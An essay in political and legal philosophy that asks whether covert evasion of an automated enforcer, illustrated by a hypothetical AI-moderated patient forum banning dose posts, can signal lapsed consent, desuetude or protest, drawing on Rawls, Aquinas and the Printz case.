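# Evasion of an automated enforcer: legitimate resistance, and what it shows about a rule

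## What counts as evading an automated enforcer

Evasion is breaking or getting round a rule in a way meant to escape detection or sanction. People evade taxes, drafts and censors, and theorists disagree about whether they are merely cheating or are refusing something they have a right to refuse. Automated enforcers complicate this disagreement. They are systems, such as speed cameras and content filters, that detect breaches of a rule and block or punish them with little or no human decision in each case.

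In a hypothetical forum for people with a chronic illness, an AI system writes and enforces the rules for 9,000 members. It bans posts that state a dose of a prescription medicine, because a dose that suits one patient can harm another. A few months later, 3,000 members still post doses, disguised with nicknames and private shorthand. Some think the ban is wrong because they see a doctor twice a year and other patients' experience is the best information they have. Others would vote to keep the ban but want an answer tonight about their own tablets. Rejecting a rule and being tempted to break it are different causes of evasion, but here they can produce identically worded posts.

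Someone who rejects the ban can break it openly. A member could post her dose under her own name, say that she is breaking the rule and why, and take the suspension. This open disobedience comes close to what philosophers call civil disobedience. On the most widely accepted account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* traces to John Rawls, civil disobedience is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. The entry contrasts two conscripts who oppose the same war. One refuses openly and faces arrest, while the other dodges the draft in secret, which some theorists call conscientious evasion. Both may be equally sincere, so a moral motive alone does not make evasion open disobedience. Evasion is covert resistance when it is motivated at least partly by a judgement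 that the rule or its maker is wrong, and how much respect it deserves is disputed.

People can also defeat a rule without hiding, by following only its letter. If the ban covers posts that state a dose, a member can link to a page elsewhere that states it. This is lawful avoidance, and companies practise it on a much larger scale. Many data-protection laws attach duties to personal data, roughly data that identify someone or could do so, and these duties usually end once the data stop being personal. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) describes how firms can design AI systems to avoid these duties. One example is a private data deal between Google and Mastercard that used secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a result from their joint records without showing one another the records. The two firms could combine what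 each knew about its users and justify this by claiming that privacy law did not cover the data. Yew and colleagues assume that the cryptography works as promised, but object that surveillance still grows while the firms comply on paper.

It can be hard to say what the letter of a machine-enforced rule is. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, points out that technology can set a norm as well as enforce one. But when a forum has announced a ban on stating doses, the rule is the standard the authority expects people to follow, and the filter is a more or less accurate attempt to catch breaches. If the rule were whatever the filter blocks, a disguised post that got through would break nothing, and nobody could evade the rule successfully.

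A member may write that her doctor has put her on half the usual amount, without knowing that the system treats this as a dose. She may have broken the rule, but she has not evaded it, because she was not trying to escape anything. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar line for civil disobedience, which nobody can commit without knowing that they are breaking the law.) The vaguer the rule, the more often members break it unknowingly. These cases make evaders harder to count, because one member may innocently use the same phrase that another chooses to get past the filter.

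### Punishing a breach and preventing it

Custers describes two main ways that technology enforces law. The first is surveillance followed by a sanction. A speed camera registers an offence, and in many countries an almost fully automated process then prints and sends the fine. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) observe in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that, for some crimes, machines can now detect the offence, identify the offender and impose the punishment with no human involved. The second is what Custers calls technoregulation, where the design of a thing makes the breach impossible. For instance, geofencing software stops a drone from flying near an airport.

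Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, calls the second method an "impossibility structure" when a government mandates it. Traditional crime-fighting works by convincing people that they "shouldn't" do something, while these structures make it so that they "can't". In an early American example from the 1970s, the federal road-safety regulator briefly required every new car to have an ignition interlock, so that nobody could drive without wearing a seatbelt. Drivers complained of Big Brother, and Congress forbade the Department of Transportation to require the device.

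The forum's system could publish every post, then delete those that state a dose and suspend the users who wrote them, or it could block those posts before they appear. The choice affects what information the system collects. Punishing after the fact creates a record of who broke the rule, when, in what words, and whether they did it again after a suspension. If there is an appeal, the record also includes the user's reasons. Custers imagines a driver caught speeding whose wife, in the seat beside him, has just gone into labour. Unlike the camera, a court can take that into account.

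Prevention tends to leave less of a record, though how much less depends on the design. Rich notes that a device that must distinguish unlawful conduct from lawful has to collect some information, as a speed governor has to measure the car's speed. Such a device may well also collect data on conduct that falls just short of an offence. A barrier that treats everyone alike collects nothing. Rich's example is a mandate for bars and automatic deadbolts on every home, which would keep burglars out without recording their attempts. Even a filter that logs every blocked post has no record of the member who never wrote her post because she knew it would be blocked.

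This is the basis of Custers's worry about perfect enforcement, meaning enforcement that catches every breach or makes breach impossible. Non-compliance occasionally reveals that a rule is unfair or out of date, and an authority that has abolished non-compliance can easily miss this. The seatbelt interlock is a partial counterexample, since the objection to it reached Congress through public outcry, without a tally of violations. But American drivers could complain to a legislature, while the members of a forum may have only the system that wrote the rule to complain to.

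Whichever method it uses, an enforcer records only the evasion it detects. Suppose one in three of the forum's members disguise their posts, 3,000 in all, and the system catches 600 of them. Its log then shows evasion by only one member in fifteen. If an improved detector catches 1,200, the log shows evasion doubling, although no member has changed what they do. The 600 are probably a poor sample as well. Clumsy disguises are easier to detect, so the log will underrepresent the most careful evaders, who may be the most committed opponents of the ban or just the most practised at getting round it. It will also contain some honest mistakes. The figure of one in three is stipulated in this example, but the system would have to estimate it, and even an accurate figure would still need interpreting.

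### Compliance, consent and legitimacy

Most of the other 6,000 members post nothing about doses. This shows that they comply with the ban, meaning that their conduct fits the rule, but not that they support it. Consent is acceptance of a rule or authority by someone who could have refused. Legitimacy is the authority's right to make and enforce the rule, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has this right. The four often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

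Hume gives an example of bare compliance in *Of the Original Contract*. The subjects of a newly established government obey it "more from fear and necessity" than from any sense of obligation. Over time, Hume thought, they come to regard as lawful a family they once saw as usurpers, although nobody ever asked for their consent. Suppose one of these later subjects firmly believes in the family's title but smuggles brandy past its customs men. If neither force nor the passage of time gives a right to rule, this is a case of perceived legitimacy without actual legitimacy or compliance.

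Consent alone is a stranger case, as when a man freely swears obedience to an absolute ruler, believes the ruler has no right to it, and disobeys the first order he gets. His consent is insincere but still counts as consent, according to Simmons (1979) in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. It may not give the ruler any right to be obeyed, though. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that nobody could bind himself to arbitrary power even by agreeing to it, while Simmons thinks that such consent can sometimes bind.

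A properly appointed water inspector would have legitimacy alone if the whole town ignored her, had never agreed to her authority, and wrongly believed she was a fraud. Classic consent theorists deny that this is possible, because they think a government's authority comes from the consent of the people under it. Those who think authority depends on the quality of the government instead can accept that such a case is possible.

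Hardly anyone has ever expressly consented to a government, which is an obvious problem for consent theory. Locke's answer, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), was tacit consent. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory thereby consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, lodges for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway". The obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment. A landowner who has given only tacit consent can sell his land and join another commonwealth, but express consent would bind him permanently. Website terms that treat use of a service as acceptance of its rules rest on much the same idea. Even where the site asks for a click, the user must accept all the terms or stay out, because, as Custers points out, a checkbox doesn't let him strike out a single clause as he could on paper.

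Hume replied that we can infer consent only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice, and most people believe they were born owing allegiance. He added that a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real option to leave. We might as well say that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A patient who compared three forums and joined this one with the ban in force resembles that foreigner. A patient with a rare disease who joined years before the ban, and whose fellow patients are all here, is nearer to the man on the ship, though by leaving he would lose company and advice, not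 his life.

Simmons accepts tacit consent, but only when people give it deliberately. In his example, the chairman of a board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. The silent members have consented because they knew that consent was in question, how and for how long they could object, and when the time for objecting had run out. Simmons adds two conditions that matter more for politics: the means of dissent must be reasonable and reasonably easy, and the consequences of dissenting must not be extremely detrimental. If a member could object only by cutting off an arm, or if every objector went to prison, the chairman could not infer consent from silence. Silence would still count as consent if members were merely nervous about speaking up to the chairman.

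By that standard, the forum's quiet members have consented to the ban only if someone asked them. An announcement with two weeks for objections, and no penalty for objecting, would probably be enough. It would not be enough if the system deleted the objections, which could easily happen because it is hard to argue for sharing doses without mentioning one. Simmons's conditions require a way to object, not a way to disobey. Silence can therefore count as consent even if nobody can beat the filter, provided members could openly oppose it and chose not to. If they have no way to object, their silence doesn't count as consent, even if the filter is easy to evade.

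Some later writers give tacit consent a larger role. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads it as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence as the test and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. A member's disguised posts might help to rebut Davis's presumption, or might count as a kind of dissent under Cíbik's definition, but only if she evades the ban because she rejects it. A reader can't tell this from the posts alone, because a member who merely gave in to temptation could have written the same ones.

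Two questions remain about the forum and any automated enforcer in its position. When does widespread evasion show that consent is missing? And should the enforcer respond by suppressing the evasion or by norm revision, which means changing the rule's content, scope or sanction in light of how people behave? Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, although desuetude, the doctrine that a law loses force after long disuse, treats them as one. Some habitual drunk drivers may never have accepted the alcohol limit, but it is still worth enforcing against them. Every member of the forum might consent to a ban on stating doses, and the ban might still need rewriting because nobody can tell whether "half the usual amount" breaks it.

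## The view that a rule lapses when people stop observing it

The classic argument for desuetude comes from Julian, a second-century Roman jurist, in a passage later included in the emperor Justinian's Digest. Julian thought that statutes bind people only because the people have accepted them. People can show their acceptance by voting or by what they do, which is why unwritten custom binds them too. Julian saw no important difference between the two, so he concluded that if a vote can repeal a statute, a general habit of ignoring it can too. *Dealing with Dead Crimes* (Johnson, 2022) quotes a translation that describes this as repeal "with the tacit consent of all".

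This claim is much bolder than the claim that evasion is evidence of what people think. If Julian is right, the rule may have lapsed, and the 3,000 forum members who disguise their doses may not be breaking it. But they are one member in three, which is far short of "all", even if the compliance of the rest doesn't amount to support.

### When disregard becomes a custom

To treat a law as lapsed, Roman lawyers required a long failure to punish combined with public disregard so widespread that one could infer a custom of ignoring the law. Disuse alone was not enough, because a law can go unenforced when nobody breaks it or, as Johnson notes, when the emperor let off a rare offender for his merits. The German jurists who revived the doctrine in the nineteenth century kept this requirement, and so did the Scots. Under it, a town's by-law against keeping bears is still valid even if nobody there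 has wanted a bear for two hundred years.

It is also unclear whose consent the custom is supposed to show. Julian's words suggest that it is the people's. But Rome by then had an emperor, and in theory the people had handed all their authority to the state. According to Johnson, long non-enforcement counted because it implied that the emperor had tacitly agreed to let the law lapse. One kind of consent can exist without the other, as when subjects ignore a law their ruler wants to enforce, or a ruler loses interest in a law his subjects still want.

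Gratian, who compiled the standard medieval textbook of church law around 1140, put more weight on the people. He wrote in his *Decretum* that promulgation establishes a law and that the practice of those who use it confirms it. His example was a decree, attributed to the early pope Telesphorus, that the clergy should give up meat from the Sunday before Lent. The clergy had not adopted the decree, and Gratian concluded that a priest who went on eating meat was not guilty of breaking it. The decree had never come into use, so this was not strictly a case of a law falling out of use. The forum's ban is only a few months old, so if any version of the argument helps members who ignored the ban from the start, it is probably Gratian's.

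Some 130 years later, Thomas Aquinas argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that law comes from a lawgiver's reason and will, and that people reveal their reason and will by deeds as well as by speech. When they do something repeatedly, it seems to come from a considered judgement. He concluded that custom can make, abolish and interpret law.

He then considered the objection that the first person to break a law does wrong, and that it would be odd for many wrongs to add up to something right. Aquinas replied that any human law will fit some cases badly, and that someone who departs from it in such a case need not be doing wrong. As conditions change, these cases can multiply until the custom shows that the law is no longer useful. But if the original reason for the law still holds, the law prevails over the custom. The medical reason for the dose ban still holds, so Aquinas would probably side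 with the ban, however many members ignored it. He did allow an exception for laws that are useless because they don't fit the habits of the country, since it is not easy to set aside the custom of a whole people. The evaders could try to claim this exception by arguing that patients customarily compare doses when they meet.

Aquinas also held that if a people is free to make its own laws, its consent, as shown by custom, counts for more than the ruler's authority, because the ruler legislates only as its representative. If it is not free, its customs have force only when the lawgiver tolerates them, since toleration seems to show approval. The forum's members can't make rules, so they belong in the second group, and their posting of doses is not tolerated, because the system deletes every dose it recognises.

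The Catholic Church still lets custom override its own law, under strict conditions. Its 1983 Code of Canon Law requires that the custom be reasonable, that it not contradict divine law, and that the legislator approve it. If that approval is not specific, the community must have kept the custom for thirty continuous years. If the law itself forbids contrary customs, only a custom that is a century old, or older than anyone can remember, can override it. Canon 25 also requires that the community intended to introduce a law. This excludes mere temptation, which Julian's argument does not clearly exclude. If everyone in a parish skips a fast for thirty years out of greed, they have not created a custom, because none of them was trying to change the rule. The same reasoning applies to forum members who accept the ban but give in to temptation.

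### The Printz test and the forum

West Virginia was the only American jurisdiction that accepted desuetude as a defence when Johnson surveyed the law in 2022. Its test comes from a case about an oil company whose owner, Charles Printz senior, found in 1986 that his manager had embezzled what turned out to be $395,515. Neither man wanted a prosecution. Printz's son, a lawyer, drew up a written confession and a repayment agreement, and later sent the manager a letter offering him a choice between strict repayment terms and criminal charges. The talks failed, the father went to the police, and the manager pleaded guilty. The state bar's ethics committee then recommended a public reprimand for the son. He appeared to have broken a 1923 statute against accepting money, or a promise of it, in return for not prosecuting a crime.

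Writing for the state's highest court, Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz*, dismissed the charges. He held that a criminal statute can lapse if it meets three conditions:

1. The act is wrong only because the law prohibits it.
2. People have violated the statute openly, notoriously and pervasively for a long time.
3. The authorities have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

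The last reported prosecution under the 1923 statute was in 1938, and lawyers widely regarded it as acceptable for a victim to bargain for repayment instead of prosecution. Neely declared the statute void so far as it prohibited this.

Neely quoted Julian's passage in full, but he rested the doctrine mainly on whether a defendant had fair notice that the state might prosecute him. Enforcing a law that has produced no real prosecution in twenty years is unfair to the person a prosecutor picks out, much as enforcing a law too vague to understand would be. Neely remarked that the younger Printz, being a lawyer, would surely not have left "so blatant a paper trail" if he had thought he was doing wrong. Whether one relies on consent or on fair notice hardly matters when everyone breaks a law in public, but it matters a good deal in the forum.

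Neely illustrated the first condition with an obscure statute against axe murder. Even if nobody had been prosecuted under it since Lizzie Borden's acquittal in 1893, the state could still use it, because everyone understands that killing someone with an axe is wrong. The forum's ban covers some acts that would not seem wrong without it, as when a member mentions her own dose while complaining that it makes her sleepy, and others that are wrong whatever the rules are, such as urging a stranger with failing kidneys to double her tablets. Neely dealt with a similar mixture by voiding only part of the statute. A victim may ask for his money back, but demanding another $20,000 to keep quiet is extortion and still a crime. Perhaps the ban could likewise lapse for reports of one's own dose and survive for advice about somebody else's. But Neely could appeal to what everybody understands, while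 the forum's members disagree about whether a bare report is harmless, since some think another patient may copy it. Someone would have to settle that disagreement before counting any violations.

The first condition caused less trouble in *State ex rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia. Prosecutors had charged a pawnbroker under a 1981 law that required dealers in precious metals and gems to record each purchase, report it to the police or sheriff within 24 hours, and hold the item for ten days. The assistant prosecutor argued that breaking this law was wrong in itself because stealing is against the Ten Commandments. The trial judge reminded him that the pawnbroker was not charged with stealing.

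The dealers in that case also broke the law openly. An investigator surveyed the county's dealers, and the state accepted that none of them filed the reports. They had no need to hide this, and the sheriff, who believed that nobody had ever enforced the law in his county, could confirm it by finding no reports in his own files. The court blocked the trial without asking whether the dealers thought the law unjust or merely found the paperwork tiresome, so they might well have failed canon 25.

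The forum's evasion is pervasive enough, but it has lasted only a few months, and posts in private shorthand are hardly open. Shepard's argument in *Adverse Possession, Private-Zoning Waiver & Desuetude* (2011) may help the evaders slightly more. He compares desuetude to adverse possession, the doctrine under which a trespasser who occupies land openly for long enough becomes its owner. He argues that a government that neglects a prohibition should lose it, as a landowner can lose a neglected field, provided that people have broken the law in a way that gives the authorities actual or constructive notice, meaning roughly that the authorities knew or could reasonably have found out. The forum's system catches 600 evaders, which is reasonable evidence that there are more, so perhaps it has notice. But Shepard's landowner loses the field by doing nothing about the trespass, whereas the system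 deletes the evaders' posts and suspends them.

Fair notice doesn't help hidden evaders at all. A member who invents a nickname for her tablets does so because she expects the filter to be looking, and she can hardly complain of surprise when it finds her. She does better if desuetude rests on consent. When people hide only because they will be punished otherwise, their secrecy is a poor reason to treat them as accepting the rule. Even so, hidden breaches are a poor substitute for a vote. If members can't see what the others are doing, they can't knowingly join a common practice, which is what Julian and Aquinas seem to have had in mind. (Whether hidden lawbreaking can be a form of protest is a separate matter.)

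The third condition is the one an automated enforcer can never meet while it keeps working. To explain it, Neely cited the Supreme Court's description of Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives. The ban dated from 1879, but the Court could find only one prosecution, a test case, and drugstores sold contraceptives openly. The Court thought the state had a settled policy of not prosecuting and hadn't just failed to get round to it. The forum's system misses 2,400 evaders only because it doesn't recognise what they wrote, which is different from a policy of ignoring breaches.

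Human enforcement tends to lapse because it takes effort. Police officers have other work, and prosecutors would rather not bring a case that the jury won't take seriously. Each time they leave a law alone, they make a small judgement about whether it is worth enforcing, and after enough years a court can treat those judgements as a policy. The filter has no other tasks, and checking one more post takes almost no computation, so the deletions would continue at the same rate even if every member turned against the ban. The forum's operators could order the system to stop enforcing the ban, but that would be a decision of their own, and no one would need to infer one from disuse.

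### Why most American courts reject the doctrine

Some American courts once accepted that a statute could lapse through disuse. In 1840 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to apply a criminal statute, then about thirty years old, against settling on public land. Settlers had openly ignored it from the start, and reviving it without warning could have put many of them in prison. South Carolina's highest court ruled similarly in 1856 on two laws against drunkenness. But later in the century, according to Johnson, the state courts that had endorsed desuetude reversed themselves, and the rule became that a statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it or it expires on its own terms. Courts have followed this rule even when it was harsh on defendants. Pennsylvania punished fireworks sellers in Philadelphia under a 163-year-old statute that people had openly disregarded and that a digest of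 the state's laws had described as obsolete.

The usual justification for rejecting desuetude is the separation of powers. A judge who declares a statute dead has in effect repealed it, and repeal is the legislature's job. Shepard adds that courts have found no basis for desuetude in the Constitution and have thought it hopelessly indeterminate. Nobody can state exactly how many violations are enough, or over how many years.

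Suber's *Amendment by Desuetude* traces the disagreement to rival theories of what makes something a law. Legal formalists hold that a law is valid until the official procedure removes it, and that people can no more amend it by breaking it than they can amend the principle of non-contradiction by habitually reasoning badly. Acceptance theorists, such as the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart, hold that a rule is law only if people now accept it, either directly or through a further accepted rule about what counts as law. They can easily explain desuetude but don't have to endorse it, because the further rule that people accept may be that statutes last until the legislature repeals them. Suber suggests that the United States gave up desuetude as its lawyers moved from a fairly concrete belief in popular sovereignty towards formalism.

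The separation of powers is a weak reason for caution in the forum, where one system both writes and enforces the rules. A better reason, which also applies there, comes from a 1953 Supreme Court case. A restaurant company in Washington was prosecuted for refusing to serve Black customers, under two Reconstruction-era laws that nobody had enforced for over seventy-five years. One of the appeal judges thought the laws had lapsed, but the Supreme Court held that disuse had not affected their validity.

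On the second and third parts of Neely's test, those laws seem to have lapsed, since the city's restaurants had segregated their customers openly and the authorities had let them. Only the first part might have saved the laws, and only if the judges recognised racial exclusion as wrong in itself. The restaurant owners had ignored the laws without the agreement of the people the laws protected. Suber mentions an even starker case, in which a lawyer named Arthur Machen argued in 1910 that the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote on grounds of race, was void, partly because it had never been enforced in its forty years and partly because the South had never acquiesced in it. The Supreme Court enforced the amendment five years later.

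Julian's argument therefore works best for rules that protect nobody in particular, or that protect only the people breaking them. The dose ban isn't obviously either kind. The evaders may accept the risk of bad advice for themselves, but a newly diagnosed patient who copies a dose from their posts has not agreed to that risk.

Desuetude's modern defenders partly answer this by asking for less than Julian did. Alexander Bickel, an American constitutional scholar, pointed out that once the authorities stop enforcing a law, hardly anyone campaigns for its repeal, so it can outlive its support by decades. He wanted courts to refuse to apply such a law, leaving the legislature free to pass it again. Neely also accepted that the legislature can revive a lapsed statute by repassing it. A commentary in Take Care (2017), an American legal blog, recommends a version from the scholar and judge Guido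 Calabresi, in which a court suspends a long-unenforced law for a class of people until the legislature has reconsidered it.

Under these proposals, people who break a law don't repeal it, but they can help force a new decision about it, and the people the law protects can take part in that decision. This seems to me much better than tacit consent. But the signal for reconsidering the law is still that officials have stopped enforcing it, and an automated enforcer won't stop on its own.

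### Leaving room to break rules

If desuetude needs imperfect enforcement, one response is to keep enforcement imperfect on purpose. The best-known popular argument for this is *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013), an essay by Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who later created the messaging app Signal. Minnesota had just legalised same-sex marriage, although its sodomy law had effectively made gay relationships a crime until 2001. Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana. Marlinspike asked readers to imagine that police in these states had caught every offender since the 1850s. Nobody would have used marijuana or seen a same-sex relationship, and it is hard to see how voters could then have decided that either should be legal.

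The polling on marijuana at least fits this story. Johnson cites a Gallup survey that found 66 per cent of Americans in favour of legalising it in 2018, against 12 per cent in 1969, and a finding that nearly half of Americans over twelve had tried it. These figures don't settle whether use changed opinion or the reverse. Marijuana laws also never came close to lapsing on Neely's test. In 2019 American police made 500,395 arrests for possessing the drug, slightly more than for all violent crimes combined. Many states had changed their laws by then while others were still making arrests, so Marlinspike's argument requires only that enough people escape enforcement for the public to learn something from them.

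People can sometimes learn the same thing lawfully. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and people elsewhere who feared the consequences could see what happened there. Marlinspike's argument is much stronger when every jurisdiction forbids the same thing, as every American state forbade sodomy until Illinois repealed its law in the early 1960s. The forum is an intermediate case. Its operators could look at other patient forums or at posts from before the ban, but they would learn little about a new medicine from either if every forum used the same moderation system.

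Custers makes a more general argument with an analogy from biology. Sexual reproduction and mutation keep producing variation within a species, and natural selection favours the variants that suit their surroundings. Species with more genetic variation tend to survive better when conditions change. In a legal system, breaches and decisions not to enforce supply the variation, and legislators and courts can then keep the rules that suit people's current values and drop the rest. His example is blasphemy, which many Western countries stopped prosecuting in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of them later repealed their laws against it. He admits that most mutations do no good and that evolution is not the same as improvement.

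The analogy is weakest on who does the selecting. A cold winter kills a badly insulated animal whether or not anyone notices, but an outdated law goes away only if officials notice what people are doing instead and think it might be better. Disguised breaches make this difficult. The filter also selects, but the posts that survive it are the best disguised ones, which are not necessarily the ones most worth allowing, so anything members learn from this will mainly be how to write for the filter.

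Custers doesn't think citizens have a right to break the law, an idea he calls an oxymoron. If people could choose which rules to follow, there would be no point in having any. But he is prepared to discuss a right for enforcement officers not to enforce, and he suggests a principle of "comply or explain", under which officers start from compliance and must give a reason whenever they let a breach go. His proposal leaves little room for evasion, because it gives discretion to someone in authority who has seen the breach.

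Hartzog and colleagues observe that legislators, when writing laws, have generally assumed that catching offenders is expensive and that officers will use their judgement. In an experiment on a commuting route, the researchers found that an automated system sampling a car's speed continuously could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets in an hour's trip. The stretch of road usually had two police cars at most. A speed limit enforced like that is, in practice, a far harsher law than the one the legislature passed, even with the same wording.

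Their remedy is to conserve inefficiency, which means that an authority that automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or punishment) should generally preserve human judgement or delay at another. In Modesto, California, a police officer spent hours each day checking possible red-light violations recorded by cameras, and rejected about 20 per cent of them. An ordinance in Iowa City went further and barred automated traffic surveillance unless an officer was present, saw the violation and issued the ticket in person.

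These precautions are all sensible, but some correct mistakes while others let violators go. The Modesto officer threw out cases when the photograph was poor or a large vehicle blocked the line, but a clearly photographed driver still got a ticket. A human moderator in the forum could similarly clear the member who innocently wrote "half the usual amount", without letting anyone state a dose. The Iowa City ordinance lets many drivers who break the law go unpunished. Hartzog and colleagues need this second kind of inefficiency for their claim that society must have some ability to break the law in order to grow, but they spend much more of their article on the first kind and give the claim only a few sentences.

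### Who gets away with it

Gaps in enforcement help some people more than others. In the forum, a member of ten years' standing knows the nicknames and has friends who will explain new ones. A patient who received her diagnosis last week, or who is writing in her third language, asks a plain question and gets suspended, though she may well need the information more. Some of the slack that Hartzog and colleagues want has the same defect. They think the law should sometimes expressly permit countermeasures against surveillance, but it would then be lenient only for people who know how to shield themselves. Those people would also have less reason to campaign for a change, because they would already have what they wanted.

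Marlinspike could reply that it doesn't matter very much who gets the experience, since a few people can try something and the rest can learn from them. This may be right about the public benefit, but the people who are clumsy at evasion still get punished, and the rest can't learn anything until somebody talks. Voters in Minnesota, for example, did not come to know gay couples through relationships that stayed completely secret.

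The other objection is that slack in enforcement lets officials choose whom to punish. In the 1990s an Idaho prosecutor charged eight pregnant high-school girls and their boyfriends with fornication. Police had arrested most of the girls after they applied for public assistance. In 2018 a New Jersey officer used a century-old law requiring bells on bicycles to stop a Black cyclist he thought was acting suspiciously. Johnson, who collects these cases, argues that such laws are dangerous because almost everyone ignores them, so an official can find a violation whenever it is convenient.

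Take Care describes a similar problem in immigration enforcement. In 2017 American agents arrested the father and brother of Daniela Vargas, a 22-year-old who had lived in the country for fifteen years. They told her they knew her own protection from deportation had lapsed but were giving her a "hall pass". Two weeks later she spoke about the arrests at a press conference, and agents promptly arrested her too. Her supporters accused the agents of retaliation. Whether or not they were right, an informal exemption like the hall pass makes such an accusation possible.

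Long non-enforcement is supposed to be evidence that a law has lapsed, but it also turns the law into a tool for harassment. A speed camera, by contrast, fines everyone who passes too fast. Hartzog and colleagues concede that keeping police discretion has a cost, and they cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argues that automated traffic enforcement could eliminate many of the pretextual stops that fall on minority drivers.

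Uniform enforcement might even get bad laws repealed sooner. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no more effective method than strict enforcement, and the short life of the seatbelt interlock supports him. I doubt that a state could send drivers 500 tickets an hour for long either. But Grant's method works only when the law burdens enough people with enough influence. Strict enforcement of Minnesota's sodomy law in 1950 would have filled the prisons with a small and despised minority, and most voters would probably have thought the law was working properly. The forum's evaders are also a minority, and they have nobody to vote for.

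The case for leaving room for departures from a rule seems strongest where the rule burdens a minority who can't get it changed by ordinary means, and there the authority would do best to be open about the room it leaves. Custers's "comply or explain" partly does this. He suggests that technology could register each departure from the rules, which would make officers more consistent. A published record would also make it harder to exempt one person and then withdraw the exemption for a bad reason. In the forum, the system could announce a three-month trial in which members may report their own doses on one labelled board, which newly diagnosed patients could use as easily as veteran members. The operators could also give every rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it. Suber compares desuetude to an implied expiry clause with no fixed date, and an explicit clause would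 work even if the enforcer never stopped applying the rule. Algorithms could also drop unneeded rules.

All of these replace a breach with some kind of permission, so they work only if the authority grants it. An enforcer that is confident in a mistaken view about doses won't run the trial, and will renew the ban every time it expires. Members who evade the filter don't have to persuade the enforcer first. They may be acting unfairly, and often selfishly, but they can produce evidence that the enforcer would never have collected.

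## Whether hidden lawbreaking can be a form of protest

Producing evidence about a rule is different from protesting it. A forum member who disguises a dose may think the ban is wrong, but she words her post so that the enforcer won't detect the dose. Philosophers usually understand protest as something a person says to other people, who can't respond unless they know it has happened.

The American essayist Henry David Thoreau opposed slavery both openly and in secret. In 1846 he went to jail in Concord, Massachusetts, for refusing to pay a tax. He had refused partly to protest slavery, and he later lectured on his reasons. He also helped people who had escaped from slavery, and kept quiet about it. On the strictest view, only the tax refusal could count as protest, although his motive for both was much the same.

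### The case for openness

The best-known account of why openness matters comes from Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He treats civil disobedience as a way of addressing the majority. Someone who sits down at a segregated lunch counter asks the majority to compare the law with principles of justice it already accepts. She rejects one law but keeps what Rawls calls fidelity to law, meaning respect for the legal system as a whole. In a passage quoted by *Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, he writes that civil disobedience takes place "openly with fair notice" and is "not covert or secretive".

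Rawls classes secret lawbreaking, such as the principled draft dodger's, separately as conscientious evasion. His examples are covert breaches of a fugitive slave law, in a passage reproduced in translation by Éduscol, a French government website for teachers. He contrasts evasion with conscientious refusal, such as Thoreau's refusal to pay tax, which the authorities presumably know about. Neither is in itself an appeal to the majority's sense of justice.

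Martin Luther King was sterner. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) he wrote that he in no sense advocated "evading or defying the law", as a rabid segregationist would, because that would lead to anarchy. He held that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and lovingly, and be willing to accept the penalty. He had a particular reason to insist on this, because he was urging white southerners to obey the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools, which many were evading, and he had to explain how his own lawbreaking differed from theirs.

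Defenders of openness think it proves several things about the lawbreaker, including sincerity. Rawls remarks that it is hard to convince other people that we are acting from conscience, or even to be sure of it ourselves. A member who posts her dose under her own name accepts a ten-day suspension for her opinion, which someone who merely wanted a quick answer would have no reason to do.

She has also shown some respect for the members who disagree with her, because they know what she did and can tell her it was dangerous. The secret evader gets her answer tonight while members who obey the ban wait for their next appointment, and she gives none of them a chance to object.

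Openness also lets others understand the message as protest. An evader's friends can decode the dose she wrote in shorthand, but they can't tell from it that she thinks the ban is unjust.

Readability is the hardest of these points for a defender of covert protest to answer. The argument from sincerity is weaker, because people's willingness to accept a penalty depends on how much they would lose as well as on what they believe. A patient who relies on the forum every day loses far more in a ten-day suspension than one who logs in once a month. If she hides to avoid that loss, she may be just as sincere as someone who protests openly.

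Civil disobedience may not have to be open from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that advance warning lets the authorities stop the act. Some theorists therefore accept a covert breach as civil disobedience if the person claims it afterwards. Their examples include Edward Snowden, who secretly took classified documents about American surveillance, leaked them, and later defended himself in public. A forum member could similarly post disguised doses for a month and then list them all under her own name. Until then, nobody could tell her from any other evader.

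Rawls also limits his theory to a nearly just society with a legitimately established democratic authority, where a protester who persuades the majority can get the law changed. On the forum, the system makes the rules, so the ban might stay even if every member came to oppose it. If the system blocks posts before they appear, a member who states her dose openly would be suspended without reaching the other members, whereas a disguised post might reach them.

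### Hiding a fugitive slave

Suppose an Ohio farmer in 1852 finds a man who has escaped from slavery in Kentucky. She hides him in her barn for two nights, then drives him north under a load of sacks. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 makes this a federal crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. She thinks the Act is wicked, and she tells nobody what she has done.

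On Rawls's account this is conscientious evasion, and she has said nothing to the majority. That doesn't mean she did wrong, because Rawls is only classifying kinds of dissent here. His theory also assumes a nearly just society, and a country that held more than three million people in slavery was far from that.

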